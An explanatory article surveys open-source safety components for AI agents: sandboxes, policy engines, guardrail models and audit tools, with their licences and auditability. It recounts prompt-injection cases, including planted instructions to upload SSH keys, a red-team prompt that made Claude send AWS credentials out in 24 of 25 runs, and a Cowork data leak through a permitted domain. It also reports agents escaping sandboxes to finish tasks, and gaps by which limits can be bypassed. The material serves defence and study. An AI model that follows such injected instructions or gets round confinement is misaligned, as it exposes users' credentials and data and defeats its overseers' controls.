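# Open-source safety components for AI agents: auditing, maintenance and responsibility

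## What are the safety components of an AI agent, and what is released when one is open source?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as opening files, running commands, looking things up online or placing an order through a web service. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker (2026) adapts a definition from the developer Simon Willison, describing an agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop. A safety component is a separable piece of software that limits, checks or records what an agent does, or tests how it behaves.

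Technology companies write these components for their own products, and since 2025 several have also published them as open source, under a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute the code. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released one tool for confining agents and another for testing models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released two models that classify text as acceptable or not. Microsoft, the chip designer NVIDIA and Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), published more components in 2026. NVIDIA launched its wider Open Agent Safety Platform that September. The launch followed several incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026). By 20 November 2026 the Agent Security Index, an independent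 catalogue, listed 102 tools for securing agents, 42 of them as open source.

### A coding agent at work

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails and to fix the code. She types the request into the harness, a program on her laptop that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. The harness sends the model her request, along with standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of the available tools. A harness usually does more than this. The one in Strands, AWS's toolkit for building agents, also handles memory and saved sessions, and trims long conversations.

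The model cannot open a file by itself, so it returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Here, the call names the file-reading tool and gives the location of the failing test. The harness carries out the call, adds the file's contents to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The model's next calls might run the test, change a line and run the test again. The loop ends when the model replies in plain text without a tool call.

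The model receives all its input as text, including the developer's request, her source code and any web page the agent has opened. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, which the agent may follow as if its user had given them. For example, someone might add a line to the documentation of a library the project uses, invisible on the screen, that instructs AI agents to upload the developer's SSH keys, the files that let her log in to other computers. The model may then produce a tool call to upload them. Because the harness runs on her laptop with her permissions, the upload succeeds unless something blocks it.

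This sort of damage can happen without an attacker. Help Net Security's *Nono*, an article about a sandbox from the company nolabs, lists mistyped commands and file paths the model made up among the causes. It gives the example of an agent that opens a configuration file and finds a working cloud password in plain text.

The oldest remedy is to ask the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default requests permission before it changes a file or runs most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) concedes that people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. Safety components take over part of the job of checking the agent's actions.

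### Four kinds of component

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and networks a program can reach. It takes a command and a list of permitted folders and network addresses, and returns the command's ordinary result, or an error if the command tries to reach anything not on the list. In the developer's case, the upload fails because the attacker's address is not on the list. Anthropic insists that a sandbox limit both files and networks, since an agent with free network access could leak the keys, and one with free file access could escape the sandbox by tampering with files and then reach the network. The company also reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

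Sandboxes differ in how much they enclose. Strands distinguishes between running the whole agent inside a sandbox and running only its commands and file operations there, with the harness kept outside on trusted machines. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic uses a different sandbox design for each of Claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

A sandbox restricts what an agent can access, whatever causes the agent to overreach. It does not stop the agent from misusing what it is allowed to access, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Strands Box*. For example, if a developer has given the agent access to the site where her team keeps its code, the agent can publish a broken version there.

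A policy engine addresses that gap. It is software that checks each proposed tool call, recorded as who wants to do what to which object, against written rules and then allows or refuses it. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that the engine in AWS's AgentCore Policy sits outside the model. Because no language model takes part in the decision, the answer is quick and is always the same for the same call under the same rules and circumstances. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* reports a delay of under a tenth of a millisecond for 99 decisions in 100.

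Cedar, AWS's earlier language for writing such rules, treats every request in isolation. Dogwood, the language AWS published in August 2026, adds conditions about what the agent has already done. A sample rule on the Strands site forbids `git push`, the command that sends code to a shared repository, unless the project's tests have run successfully within the past hour. That rule would have stopped the broken version. Zorz also reports rules that cap payments at $100 a day and limit chat messages to three in ten minutes. When the engine refuses the fourth message, it names the rule so that the agent can wait. A policy engine can therefore stop an agent from using permitted tools in the wrong order, too often or on the wrong object. It can only apply rules that somebody thought to write, and only to actions that pass through it. In Strands Box, the AWS product that Zorz describes, if the user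 grants the agent direct access to files, its reads and writes to those files bypass the engine.

Some judgements are hard to write down as rules of this kind. Whether a sentence in a documentation page is advice to programmers or a trap for agents depends on what it means. For such cases, developers train guardrail models to classify an agent's inputs, outputs or actions as acceptable or not. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model takes a policy written in ordinary language and a text to judge under it, and returns a verdict with the reasoning behind it. The developer decides what to do with the verdict. Traditional classifiers instead infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so developers have to retrain them when the policy changes.

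OpenAI built its models to assess messages and chats. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* describes a family of four smaller models designed for agents, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. They sort threats in incoming text into five classes, including prompt injection and tool abuse, and threats in outgoing text into two, hazardous actions and leaks of sensitive information. Classification takes 45 to 57 milliseconds in the fast mode. A model like this could flag the documentation page before the harness passes it on, or the upload command before the harness runs it.

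A guardrail model's verdict is an estimate and can be wrong. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the larger safeguard model scored 46.3% on an internal test and the smaller one 43.6%, against 52.2% for the tool the company uses itself. The test counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected label under every one of several policies at once, which makes the scores look worse than they are. SingGuard's developers report scores above 94% on F1, a measure that combines missed threats and false alarms, but they chose the benchmarks themselves, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its models, and that its models need too much time and computing power to run easily on everything that passes through a large platform.

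Audit tools run separately from the developer's task, usually before a model goes into service. They test the model in invented situations and report how it behaved. With Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, the tester supplies a target model and a description of a scenario. An auditor model simulates the scenario, the target responds, and a judge model scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), cooperation with harmful requests and similar tendencies. The tester then receives the transcripts and scores. A tester could use such a tool to plant a hidden instruction in a document and see how often the target follows it.

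Audit tools are meant to find bad tendencies in a model that nobody has noticed. They don't block anything, and their findings apply to real use only to the extent that the test resembles it. Anthropic acknowledges that models can often tell when they are being tested, so Petri 3.0 has an add-on, Dish, that can run the test scenarios with the real product's system prompt and harness (which Anthropic calls a "scaffold"). "Audit" can also refer to logging software that records what an agent did step by step, as it does in the Agent Security Index.

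In practice, a single project can combine several kinds of safety component. *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime*, an online reference page, describes a sandbox as a complement to input filters, policy engines and activity logs, not a replacement for them. Strands Box combines a sandbox with a policy engine that must approve the agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic. Microsoft's toolkit has a policy engine and six other packages, including one for agents' identities and one with an emergency stop.

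### What a release contains

The main part of a released sandbox or policy engine is source code, the text programmers write and a computer can turn into a running program. The release may also include tests, which check that the code works as intended, and build scripts, which turn the code into an installable package. Microsoft reports more than 9,500 tests for its toolkit. The project also publishes provenance, which is signed evidence of the source code and build process that produced a package. It fixes the exact versions of the outside software that its automated build tools use.

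Rules are separate from the policy engine that applies them, but the engine is of little use without them, and the samples that publishers supply do not fit every company. In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the consultancy Rubinlake expects most teams to find deciding who owns the rule files a greater burden than the engine itself. Publishers can also release rules separately. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of written policies for gpt-oss-safeguard five months after the model came out. An audit tool's counterpart to rules is its set of scenarios, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 of these.

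The most important part of a guardrail model is its weights, the trained parameters, though it also needs some code to run. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further, but nobody can read them line by line like a program. Publishers differ on whether to provide the training data, which would show what examples the model learned from. In its announcement, OpenAI offers the weights, developer documentation and a short technical report, but doesn't mention releasing training data. NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI*, a package for testing and hardening models, links to six datasets and to garak, a scanner that probes models for weaknesses such as prompt injection.

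### Licences

Copyright law reserves copying and modification to the owner, so others need a licence to use code even when it is public. The components described here are usually released under the MIT licence or the Apache License 2.0 (Apache-2.0). Both let anyone use, change and sell the code, including in commercial products, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Both also disclaim liability for damage. Apache-2.0 adds an explicit permission to use the contributors' patents and requires people who change a file to mark the change.

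"Open weights" means that a model's weights are available, whatever the licence terms. The weights of gpt-oss-safeguard are under Apache-2.0, so a company may build them into a product it sells. Other publishers write their own licences, which can restrict who uses the model or for what. One package can include both kinds of licence. In NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI*, the example notebook (a document that combines code with explanation) is under Apache-2.0, the other software is under an NVIDIA agreement, the models are under a separate NVIDIA licence, and one model from Meta is under Meta's own terms. An integrator, meaning the company or person who builds a component into a product or service, has to check the licence for each part.

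Some projects publish their code on terms that are not quite open source. Quarry Systems' *Sandboxing AI agents* describes agora, a system for running agents under the Business Source License. Users may read the code, run it on their own machines and build on it, but may not resell it as a hosted service. The developer says this does not meet the standard of the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences. A public page on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, is even weaker evidence that a product is open source. In April 2026, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of software projects, recorded the licence of Docker's public repository for its agent sandboxes as "other". The repository then held about 19 kilobytes, far too little for the source code of such a product.

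### Upstream and downstream

A project that publishes a component is upstream of the products that use it, and those products are downstream. The terms also apply to versions rewritten in other programming languages. PyPI's *Sandbox Runtime (Python)* describes a Python version of Anthropic's sandbox that mirrors the original, and a file in Docs.rs' *sandbox-runtime 0.1.1*, a Rust package, names Anthropic's repository as its "upstream".

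A dependency is software that another program needs to work. On Linux, for example, Anthropic's sandbox depends on bubblewrap, an existing open-source program. A maintainer is a person with authority to accept changes to a project and publish new versions. Anyone else can make a fork, a separate copy to develop independently, though many people fork a project only to prepare a change to offer its maintainers. Ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime* listed 238 forks of Anthropic's sandbox in April 2026.

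A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Scanning tools use the catalogue to warn users about vulnerabilities, which can be in dependencies the users have never heard of. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* notes that version 0.1.7 of NVIDIA's sandbox, from 3 November 2026, updated dependencies that had vulnerabilities.

### Releases current in late 2026

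Publishers label a component a "preview" to warn that it may still change in ways that break products using it. AWS gives this warning for Strands Box and advises users to pin their version, which means staying on one exact release until they choose to switch. OpenAI's help page labels gpt-oss-safeguard a research preview. Anthropic gave its sandbox the same label, and the package went through 45 versions in its first six months, but in May 2026 Willison judged it mature enough for a serious trial.

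Version numbers are a poor guide to maturity. Microsoft's toolkit is at version 4.0.0, but *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, another online reference page, lists it as a public preview in 2026, and Rubinlake tells teams to plan for migration work even at minor releases. NVIDIA advertises a "stable release cadence" for its sandbox, OpenShell, but that describes the release schedule, and version 0.1.7 changed the audit log format, which breaks setups that expect the old one. Dogwood works in AWS's paid service, but Wiggers, who wrote the InfoQ article, cautions that the reference interpreter, the openly published program that applies the rules, is not ready for production use.

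NVIDIA's *What open-source tool lets me run sandboxed AI agents* confirms OpenShell's licence, and Ecosyste.ms gives a date for its repository. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, gives the date of Petri 3.0. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, at the same time. Anthropic's announcement of Petri 3.0 and AWS's product page for Strands Box both call the software open source, but neither names a licence.

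| Release | Publisher | Kind | Licence | Date | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sandbox-runtime | Anthropic | Sandbox | Apache-2.0 | 20 October 2025 | Research preview | Anthropic; Ecosyste.ms |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Guardrail model | Apache-2.0 (open weights) | 29 October 2025 | Research preview | OpenAI |
| Safety for Agentic AI | NVIDIA | Audit scanner, guardrails and datasets | Apache-2.0 for the notebook; company licences for other software and models | Updated 17 February 2026 | Developer example | NVIDIA |
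| OpenShell | NVIDIA | Sandbox with policy rules | Apache-2.0 | Repository created 24 February 2026 | Regular releases; 0.1.7 in November 2026 | NVIDIA; Agent Security Index |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Microsoft | Policy engine and related packages | MIT | April 2026 | Public preview | Microsoft; *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* |
| Petri 3.0 | Meridian Labs, formerly Anthropic | Audit tool | Open source, licence not named in the announcement | May 2026 | Third major version, no preview label | Anthropic; Mitchell |
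| Dogwood | AWS | Policy language and interpreter | Apache-2.0 | August 2026 | Supported in AWS's service; reference interpreter not ready for production | InfoQ; Wiggers |
| Strands Box | AWS | Sandbox with policy engine | Open source, licence not named on the product page | October 2026 | Developer preview | Strands; Zorz |

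## Why is a safety component kept separate from the agent it restrains?

A separate safety component applies its limit whatever tool call the model chooses. A developer who wants to stop a coding agent from uploading her SSH keys could forbid it in the system prompt, and the company that makes the model could train it to refuse. These measures make an upload less likely but don't rule it out, because the model still chooses every tool call and a prompt injection can change its choice. Separation also lets a reviewer examine the component without studying the whole agent, and lets several products use the same component.

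### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Brooker, who works on agent safety at AWS, argues that people use agents because they can get past obstacles nobody planned for, but that this flexibility makes it hard to guarantee anything by constraining how they reason. He would put the limit in a "box" around the agent, a layer that controls which tools it can call and what it can do with them. If the box around a shop's refund agent allows one refund per order, of no more than the purchase price, the shop can work out the most it could lose without knowing what an attacker might write to the agent.

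The argument assumes that the agent has only one way to reach anything outside its environment. In AWS's cloud service, the environment that runs the agent blocks all network traffic except to a gateway, which applies the rules. Brooker adds that the permitted tools must not have side effects that an agent could exploit.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes an attack in which the model's own defences did not help. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The defences look for instructions that depart from what the user wants, and these instructions came from the user. Anthropic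 concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic could have stopped the theft. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result does not measure how often Claude would fail in ordinary use.

Claude resists most attacks that arrive by other routes. On a public benchmark for prompt injection, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers could adapt over 100 attempts, the rate rose to 5–6%. Repeated attempts do not weaken a limit on outgoing traffic in this way, though an agent may look for gaps in it. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

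A safety limit is easier to review when it has its own code. A programmer can read a sandbox's settings and the code that enforces them, but can't confirm that a model will refuse something by reading its parameters. Anthropic says one benefit of publishing its sandbox-runtime is that outsiders can audit the boundary. Separation also helped the company decide what to review. Its chat product, claude.ai, runs code inside gVisor, an existing sandbox that had withstood skilled attackers for years, so before the launch Anthropic's reviewers concentrated on the newer parts the company had built around it.

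Other companies can reuse sandbox-runtime for their own agents because it can confine any process. Anthropic says it released the program to help other teams build safer agents. GitLab, whose platform stores and tests code, uses it to confine the agents in its Duo product.

### One command in Anthropic's sandbox

Suppose the developer's agent finds that her test fails because a data file is missing. The model returns a tool call with a shell command that downloads the file from data.example.org and saves it in the project's `tests` folder. Without a sandbox, Claude Code would ask her permission before running the command. With the sandbox on, the harness passes the command to sandbox-runtime, whose settings list the folders that commands may write to and the domains (internet addresses such as example.org) they may contact.

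Sandbox-runtime starts the command under restrictions that the operating system enforces, using bubblewrap on Linux and the built-in Seatbelt feature on a Mac. The restrictions also apply to every program the command starts, so a script cannot avoid them by launching another script. The `tests` folder is inside the project, so the operating system lets the command save the file there. The command could not change a file outside the project, such as one that runs whenever she logs in.

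According to Anthropic's May 2026 account, the sandbox allows reads but confines writes to the project folder, so a company that wants to hide particular files has to block access to them. For example, the settings in GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* forbid reading `~/.ssh`, the folder where SSH keys are usually stored. They also forbid writing to the folder that holds the sandbox's own settings, where a command could otherwise try to loosen the limits on it.

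The download has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes traffic on, because the command has no direct connection to the internet. The proxy checks whether data.example.org is on the list of permitted domains. If it is, the request goes out and the file comes back. If not, the developer receives a request to approve the domain. If she refuses, the download fails and the agent has to find another way. Teams that want finer control can replace the list with their own rules for outgoing traffic.

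The proxy runs where the command can't alter it. But the developer can still make an exception, and so can the part of Claude Code that runs outside the sandbox and determines whether each command is sandboxed. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a careless click could cause that process to run a command without the sandbox.

### What the prompt figures measure

Within weeks of launching Claude Code, Anthropic noticed that users were paying less attention, and its usage data showed that they approved about 93% of permission prompts. The sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

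Neither figure measures safety. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a developer who read every prompt with care would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic does not report how many harmful requests users approved, which it would need to know to tell how much they miss. The 84% measures only the drop in prompts when the sandbox lets commands run without asking, and prompts would drop just as fast if the sandbox's limits were far too loose. This figure also comes from Anthropic's own use, and the company does not say how many people or commands it covers.

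Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Some of them may now be watching the whole task instead of checking each step. Anthropic doubts that this will last, since agents now write longer commands and people increasingly run several agents at once.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier takes over approvals from the user. By Anthropic's own measurements, it catches about 83% of the actions in which Claude goes further than the user wanted and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Roughly one in six overeager actions still gets through, and Anthropic recommends auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

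### Strands Box, Nono and NVIDIA's platform

Anthropic's proxy allows or blocks a destination regardless of what the agent has just read. If the developer permits her team's chat service, the agent can post either a summary of its work or a customer's private file there. AWS designed Strands Box, released in October 2026, so that rules can distinguish these cases.

Box also relies on the operating system to confine the agent, but it sends the agent's actions through four checkpoints listed by Zorz. One interprets shell commands and another interprets Python code. A third handles calls to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking tools to models, and the fourth is a gateway for network traffic. All four use the same policy engine, which refuses anything that no rule permits, and write to one shared history. The shared history lets a rule block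 web requests once the agent has read a file from the customer-data folder, whether through a shell command or a Python script. If each checkpoint kept its own history, the gateway would have no record of the read.

When the user grants the agent direct access to files, that access bypasses both this history and the policy engine. The rule would have no effect if the customer-data folder were among those files, so she has to leave it off the list of direct grants so that the agent can reach it only through the interpreters.

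Companies that build their own system with Dogwood, the rule language in Box, must produce a trustworthy history of events themselves. InfoQ (2026) lists the documented requirements, which include reliable timestamps, proof that recorded events are genuine, durable storage and strict separation between customers. Because the records contain sensitive data, companies also need a policy on how long to keep them. Box ran only on recent Macs at its release, but Strands has since announced a Linux version.

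Nono, the sandbox from nolabs, mainly protects passwords and keys. According to Help Net Security, it gives each tool call its own narrow permissions, which expire when the call ends, and a "phantom" credential in place of the real key. When the tool contacts an approved service, a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the real key from secure storage, such as the operating system's keychain, and inserts it into that one request. If an agent followed an injected instruction to upload its keys, it would upload only worthless phantom credentials. Strands Box does the same for keys that the user has configured.

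This protects the key from theft but does not prevent misuse of the account, since the agent can still send the approved service any request that the real key allows. The web version of Claude Code addresses part of that problem. It keeps the developer's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox, and its proxy attaches them to a request to publish code only after checking that the code is going to the branch (the line of development) that the developer configured.

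All these limits run on the same machine as the agent, so an agent that took control of the operating system could disable the limits that the system enforces. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September 2026, addresses this by adding a watchdog on separate hardware. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, the platform's software half, OpenShell, pairs each sandbox with a supervisor that checks outgoing requests, while the operating system restricts files and processes.

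The watchdog, Sentry, runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a processor that handles network traffic separately from the main computer. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that in one NVIDIA system design, this processor sits on the path between the agent and its model. Sentry can therefore observe the traffic between them even if the agent's machine is compromised. It can also quarantine an agent that tries to cross its boundary, which NVIDIA says happens within milliseconds.

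The Sentry watchdog is optional and needs supported hardware, so a developer with a laptop can use OpenShell but not Sentry. Other people will therefore find it hardest to reuse the layer that an agent has the most difficulty reaching. The Indian Express' *Amid calls for ‘pacing,’ a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026) cautions that the platform limits what an agent can do but does not by itself stop the model from making mistakes or behaving deceptively. The other sandboxes covered here have the same limitation.

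### How many requirements can fixed rules enforce?

An outside limit is only useful for requirements that a program can check. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) investigates how many requirements meet this condition. It studies "symbolic guardrails", which are checks written in ordinary code, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before the agent cancels it. A policy engine applies checks like this.

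The Carnegie Mellon University team first reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety requirements and left it to rely on common sense. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven benchmarks stated requirements precisely enough to check the agent's actions against them.

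The researchers then took three sets of requirements and judged whether any of six types of check could enforce each requirement. Two sets came from the seven benchmarks, one for an airline's customer-service agent and the other for a car's voice assistant. The third was for a medical-records assistant. Its benchmark had no safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one.

| Agent | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by fixed checks |
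|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 requirements. Most of these checks compare the details of a tool call with information the system already has, and others show the user a fixed confirmation question. Only five requirements, all medical, needed a program to follow the order of the agent's actions or track where information went. For agents like these, a company could get most of the benefit without a shared history like the one in Strands Box.

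The remaining 33 requirements included rules about tone, bans on made-up information and terms that call for judgement. Some become enforceable if a company rewrites them. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and the paper suggests blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that, but it would also turn away a customer who instead asked for her money back.

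Finally, the team ran agents on the three benchmarks with the full policy in the system prompt, both with and without the checks. Without the checks, the agents broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks. On the airline tasks, the rate was 52% with GPT-4o and 20% with the stronger GPT-5. The 78% rate came from medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to manipulate an agent that had only very general tools.

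Violations fell to zero with the checks on, but this was guaranteed because the checks blocked exactly the violations that the team counted. The more informative result is that the share of tasks completed rose in every comparison, contrary to the common objection that guardrails stop agents from finishing their work. It rose from 59% to 72% for the car assistant and from 68% to 70% for the airline agent with GPT-5, though the second difference could easily be chance. The team suggests that the error message from a blocked call identifies the rule the agent broke, so the agent can try a permitted route instead of finishing with the wrong result.

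The 74% counts every requirement equally, so it does not measure how much harm fixed rules would prevent. It also depends on the authors' own classification and, for the medical agent, on a policy that was not written by a hospital. Applying the figure to coding agents is a bigger problem, because all three test agents have a narrow job and few tools. The study treats Claude Code as a general-purpose agent, and the team found no checkable rules that apply across tasks in any of the 55 benchmarks for such agents. For a coding agent, limits on files and network addresses may be the most precise rules that anyone can write in advance.

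### The costs of separation

A separate component adds code that must work correctly. In comments that Zorz quotes, Brooker concedes that Strands Box has more code to trust than other approaches, including complex parts such as its interpreters. AWS wrote that code in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors, and tested it with large numbers of malformed inputs. But Brooker warns that "more code means more opportunity for bugs", and that a bug could let an agent bypass the policy. This weakens the argument that a separate component is easy to review, since a program that interprets Python and inspects network traffic takes far longer to check than a list of permitted folders.

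Anthropic reports that the standard isolation tools held across all its products while its own additions failed, which suggests that bugs are more likely in custom components. The clearest case involved Claude Cowork, a desktop product for general office work that runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Its list of permitted domains had to include api.anthropic.com because the product cannot work without it. An outside party reported that an attacker could hide instructions in a file in the user's folder, along with a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to a permitted address.

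The mistake was to treat an address as safe when it offered many functions, including uploads to anyone's account. Nothing had broken out of the virtual machine. Anthropic added another proxy that accepts only requests carrying the credential issued to that virtual machine. GitLab similarly notes that every service allowed in its own sandbox extends what an agent can reach.

Claude Code had a different weakness, in code Anthropic wrote itself. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, when a developer opened a downloaded project, Claude Code ran a command from the project's settings file before asking whether she trusted the folder. Anthropic explains the pattern by saying that attackers have tested the standard tools for years. That is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of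 incidents at one company, which does not report how many attacks each kind of software faced. The evidence still favours building on established tools and keeping the new part small.

A separate component can also be missing when the agent runs. GitLab's agents use the sandbox only if the sandbox program is installed and has the system permissions it needs. Otherwise the agent runs without protection, and the only sign is a warning in the log. GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting that makes such runs fail instead. The company says this setting cannot guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own software image, because the project then chooses which copy of the sandbox program GitLab finds.

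Stronger isolation can also make a product less reliable. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, which left no outside process that could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside, so Claude could still respond and help the user fix the fault. The company says the change had little effect on security.

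Cowork's virtual machine also blocked endpoint detection and response tools, which many companies use to monitor their computers for signs of an attack. The tools could detect that the virtual machine was running but not what happened inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that these are no substitute for live monitoring. A company may therefore have to choose between confining an agent more tightly and monitoring it more closely, unless the safety component itself reports what the agent does.

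Someone also has to write the rules. Brooker accepts that Dogwood policies can look hard to read and write, but says that the best coding agents already write them well. AWS supplies agents with instructions for doing so. In December 2026, AWS also previewed Greenlight, a service that drafts rules with a language model. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes the process. A team selects source material, such as its procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. The model proposes rules, and a separate program uses mathematical logic to find conflicting rules and any paths to resources the agent should not reach. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Strands Box or AWS's cloud gateway then enforces the approved rules outside the harness.

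The logical check can prove that a set of rules is consistent, but people still have to judge whether the rules match what the company wants, which can be a large job. LoanLogics, an early user that sells software for auditing mortgages, wants its agents to follow thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. Reviewers who approve long lists of drafted rules could tire, as Claude Code's users did, and a rule approved by mistake would apply to every later action it covers.

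## What can outsiders check once the code is open?

Anthropic says it published its sandbox runtime so that the boundary would be "auditable". That word can refer to five different checks: reading the design, testing the code, proving properties of a specification, confirming that an installed package came from the published code, and confirming what a running service used. Source code is enough for reading and testing. The other three checks require more evidence from the publisher or the operator of the service.

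### Reading and testing

To review a design, an outsider needs the source code, the default settings and a statement of what the component should prevent. Reading the code can reveal mistakes that ordinary use rarely exposes. For example, a program that confines an agent to certain folders has to handle symbolic links, which are shortcuts to other places on the disk. Anthropic advises developers to work out where a link leads before checking whether the agent may go there. If the program does the check first, a link inside a permitted folder could lead outside it. A reviewer can see in the code which step comes first.

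A review covers only what the publisher released. Anthropic released the program that confines a command, but another part of Claude Code decides whether to confine it. A code review also doesn't cover the material that passes through the code. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks but still feeds the model a project's README containing hidden instructions.

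Testing requires a working copy and a list of actions that should fail. Hazmat, an open-source tool that runs coding agents under a separate account on the user's computer, comes with such a test. Help Net Security's *Hazmat* describes a script that creates a temporary project, turns off the network and runs one confined command. The command writes a file to the project, then tries and fails to read a private key in the user's real home folder. A comparison afterwards shows the new file as the only change.

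The test takes about a minute and shows that two operations behave as intended on that computer with the network off. It does not cover sessions with the network on, or other ways of reaching the key. A larger set of tests, such as the 9,500 that Microsoft reports for its toolkit, covers more cases, but only cases that somebody thought to include.

### What Hazmat's proof covers

A proof can cover every case, including every tool call a model might produce. Hazmat's developers wrote a specification in TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave. A TLA+ specification lists the states the system can be in, the steps between them, and properties that must always hold. For Hazmat, one such property could be that no agent starts before the firewall rule is in force. A program called a model checker then works through the states and reports any sequence of steps that breaks a property.

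Ecosyste.ms' *Hazmat* reproduces the project's own description from April 2026. It lists the parts described as formally verified, including the order of the setup steps, the structure of the sandbox policy and the safety of backups. A catalogue entry on the same page lists nine specifications and more than 44,795 states.

The program that users install is written separately, in the language Go. If a programmer put the firewall step in the wrong place in the Go code, the specification would still pass its check. Wayne explains in *Using formal methods* that most specification languages have no easy way to verify that the code matches the specification. He also sees an advantage in this, because a team can try out a specification without changing its code or coming to depend on the specification.

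*Formal verification*, from the agent project Moltbot, gives similar warnings about the project's own specifications: they may drift away from the code, a pass covers only the states the checker explored, and some results assume the user has configured the software correctly. Anyone can download the specifications and rerun the check, but this tests the design, not the installed program.

The database company MongoDB uses the term "conformance checking" for checking whether code matches its specification. In 2020, its engineers experimented with this on two products, and they also wanted to know how to keep the code and specification consistent as the code changed. Programmers can reduce the risk of a mismatch by using a language such as Dafny, whose tools check the program itself against its specification.

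Even if the code matches its specification perfectly, the specification may allow harmful actions. Hazmat's developers acknowledged in April 2026 that an agent could still send data to almost any website over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that most sites use. Hazmat blocked a list of known bad addresses but not new ones. An agent could therefore upload a user's project files to a new address without departing from the verified design.

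### From source code to installed package

Most users install a ready-made package instead of building it from the source code. An attacker who took over a publisher's account could upload a package with code that was never in the public repository, so someone reviewing the repository would not see it. Build provenance lets users detect such a mismatch.

PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, a page on the main public store of Python packages, shows the evidence for one release, version 0.1.1 of a package called agentrust-trace. The process works as follows:

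1. A maintainer gives one exact state of the source code, known as a commit, the tag v0.1.1 and sends it to GitHub.
2. This starts an automated workflow, `publish.yml`, on a machine that GitHub runs.
3. The workflow prepares the package files and computes a digest of each. A digest is a short string that works as a fingerprint, because changing even one character of the file produces a different string.
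4. GitHub issues a token that identifies the workflow. With that token, the workflow obtains a signature on a statement that links the digest to the repository, the commit, the tag and the workflow.
5. Sigstore, a public signing service, enters the signature in a log that anyone can search.
6. A user downloads the package, computes its digest and compares it with the signed one. She also checks that the statement names the repository she expected.

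The signed statement identifies the workflow that published the file. To learn how the workflow built the file, an outsider has to read the workflow's instructions at the commit used for the build. A stricter check is to rebuild the package from that commit and compare the two files' digests, but this works only if the build produces identical files every time.

PyPI's entry also lists access to the source as "private". An outsider can verify that the package came from a particular commit but can't see what the commit contains. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, said in August that TRACE's specification and reference programs were available on GitHub.

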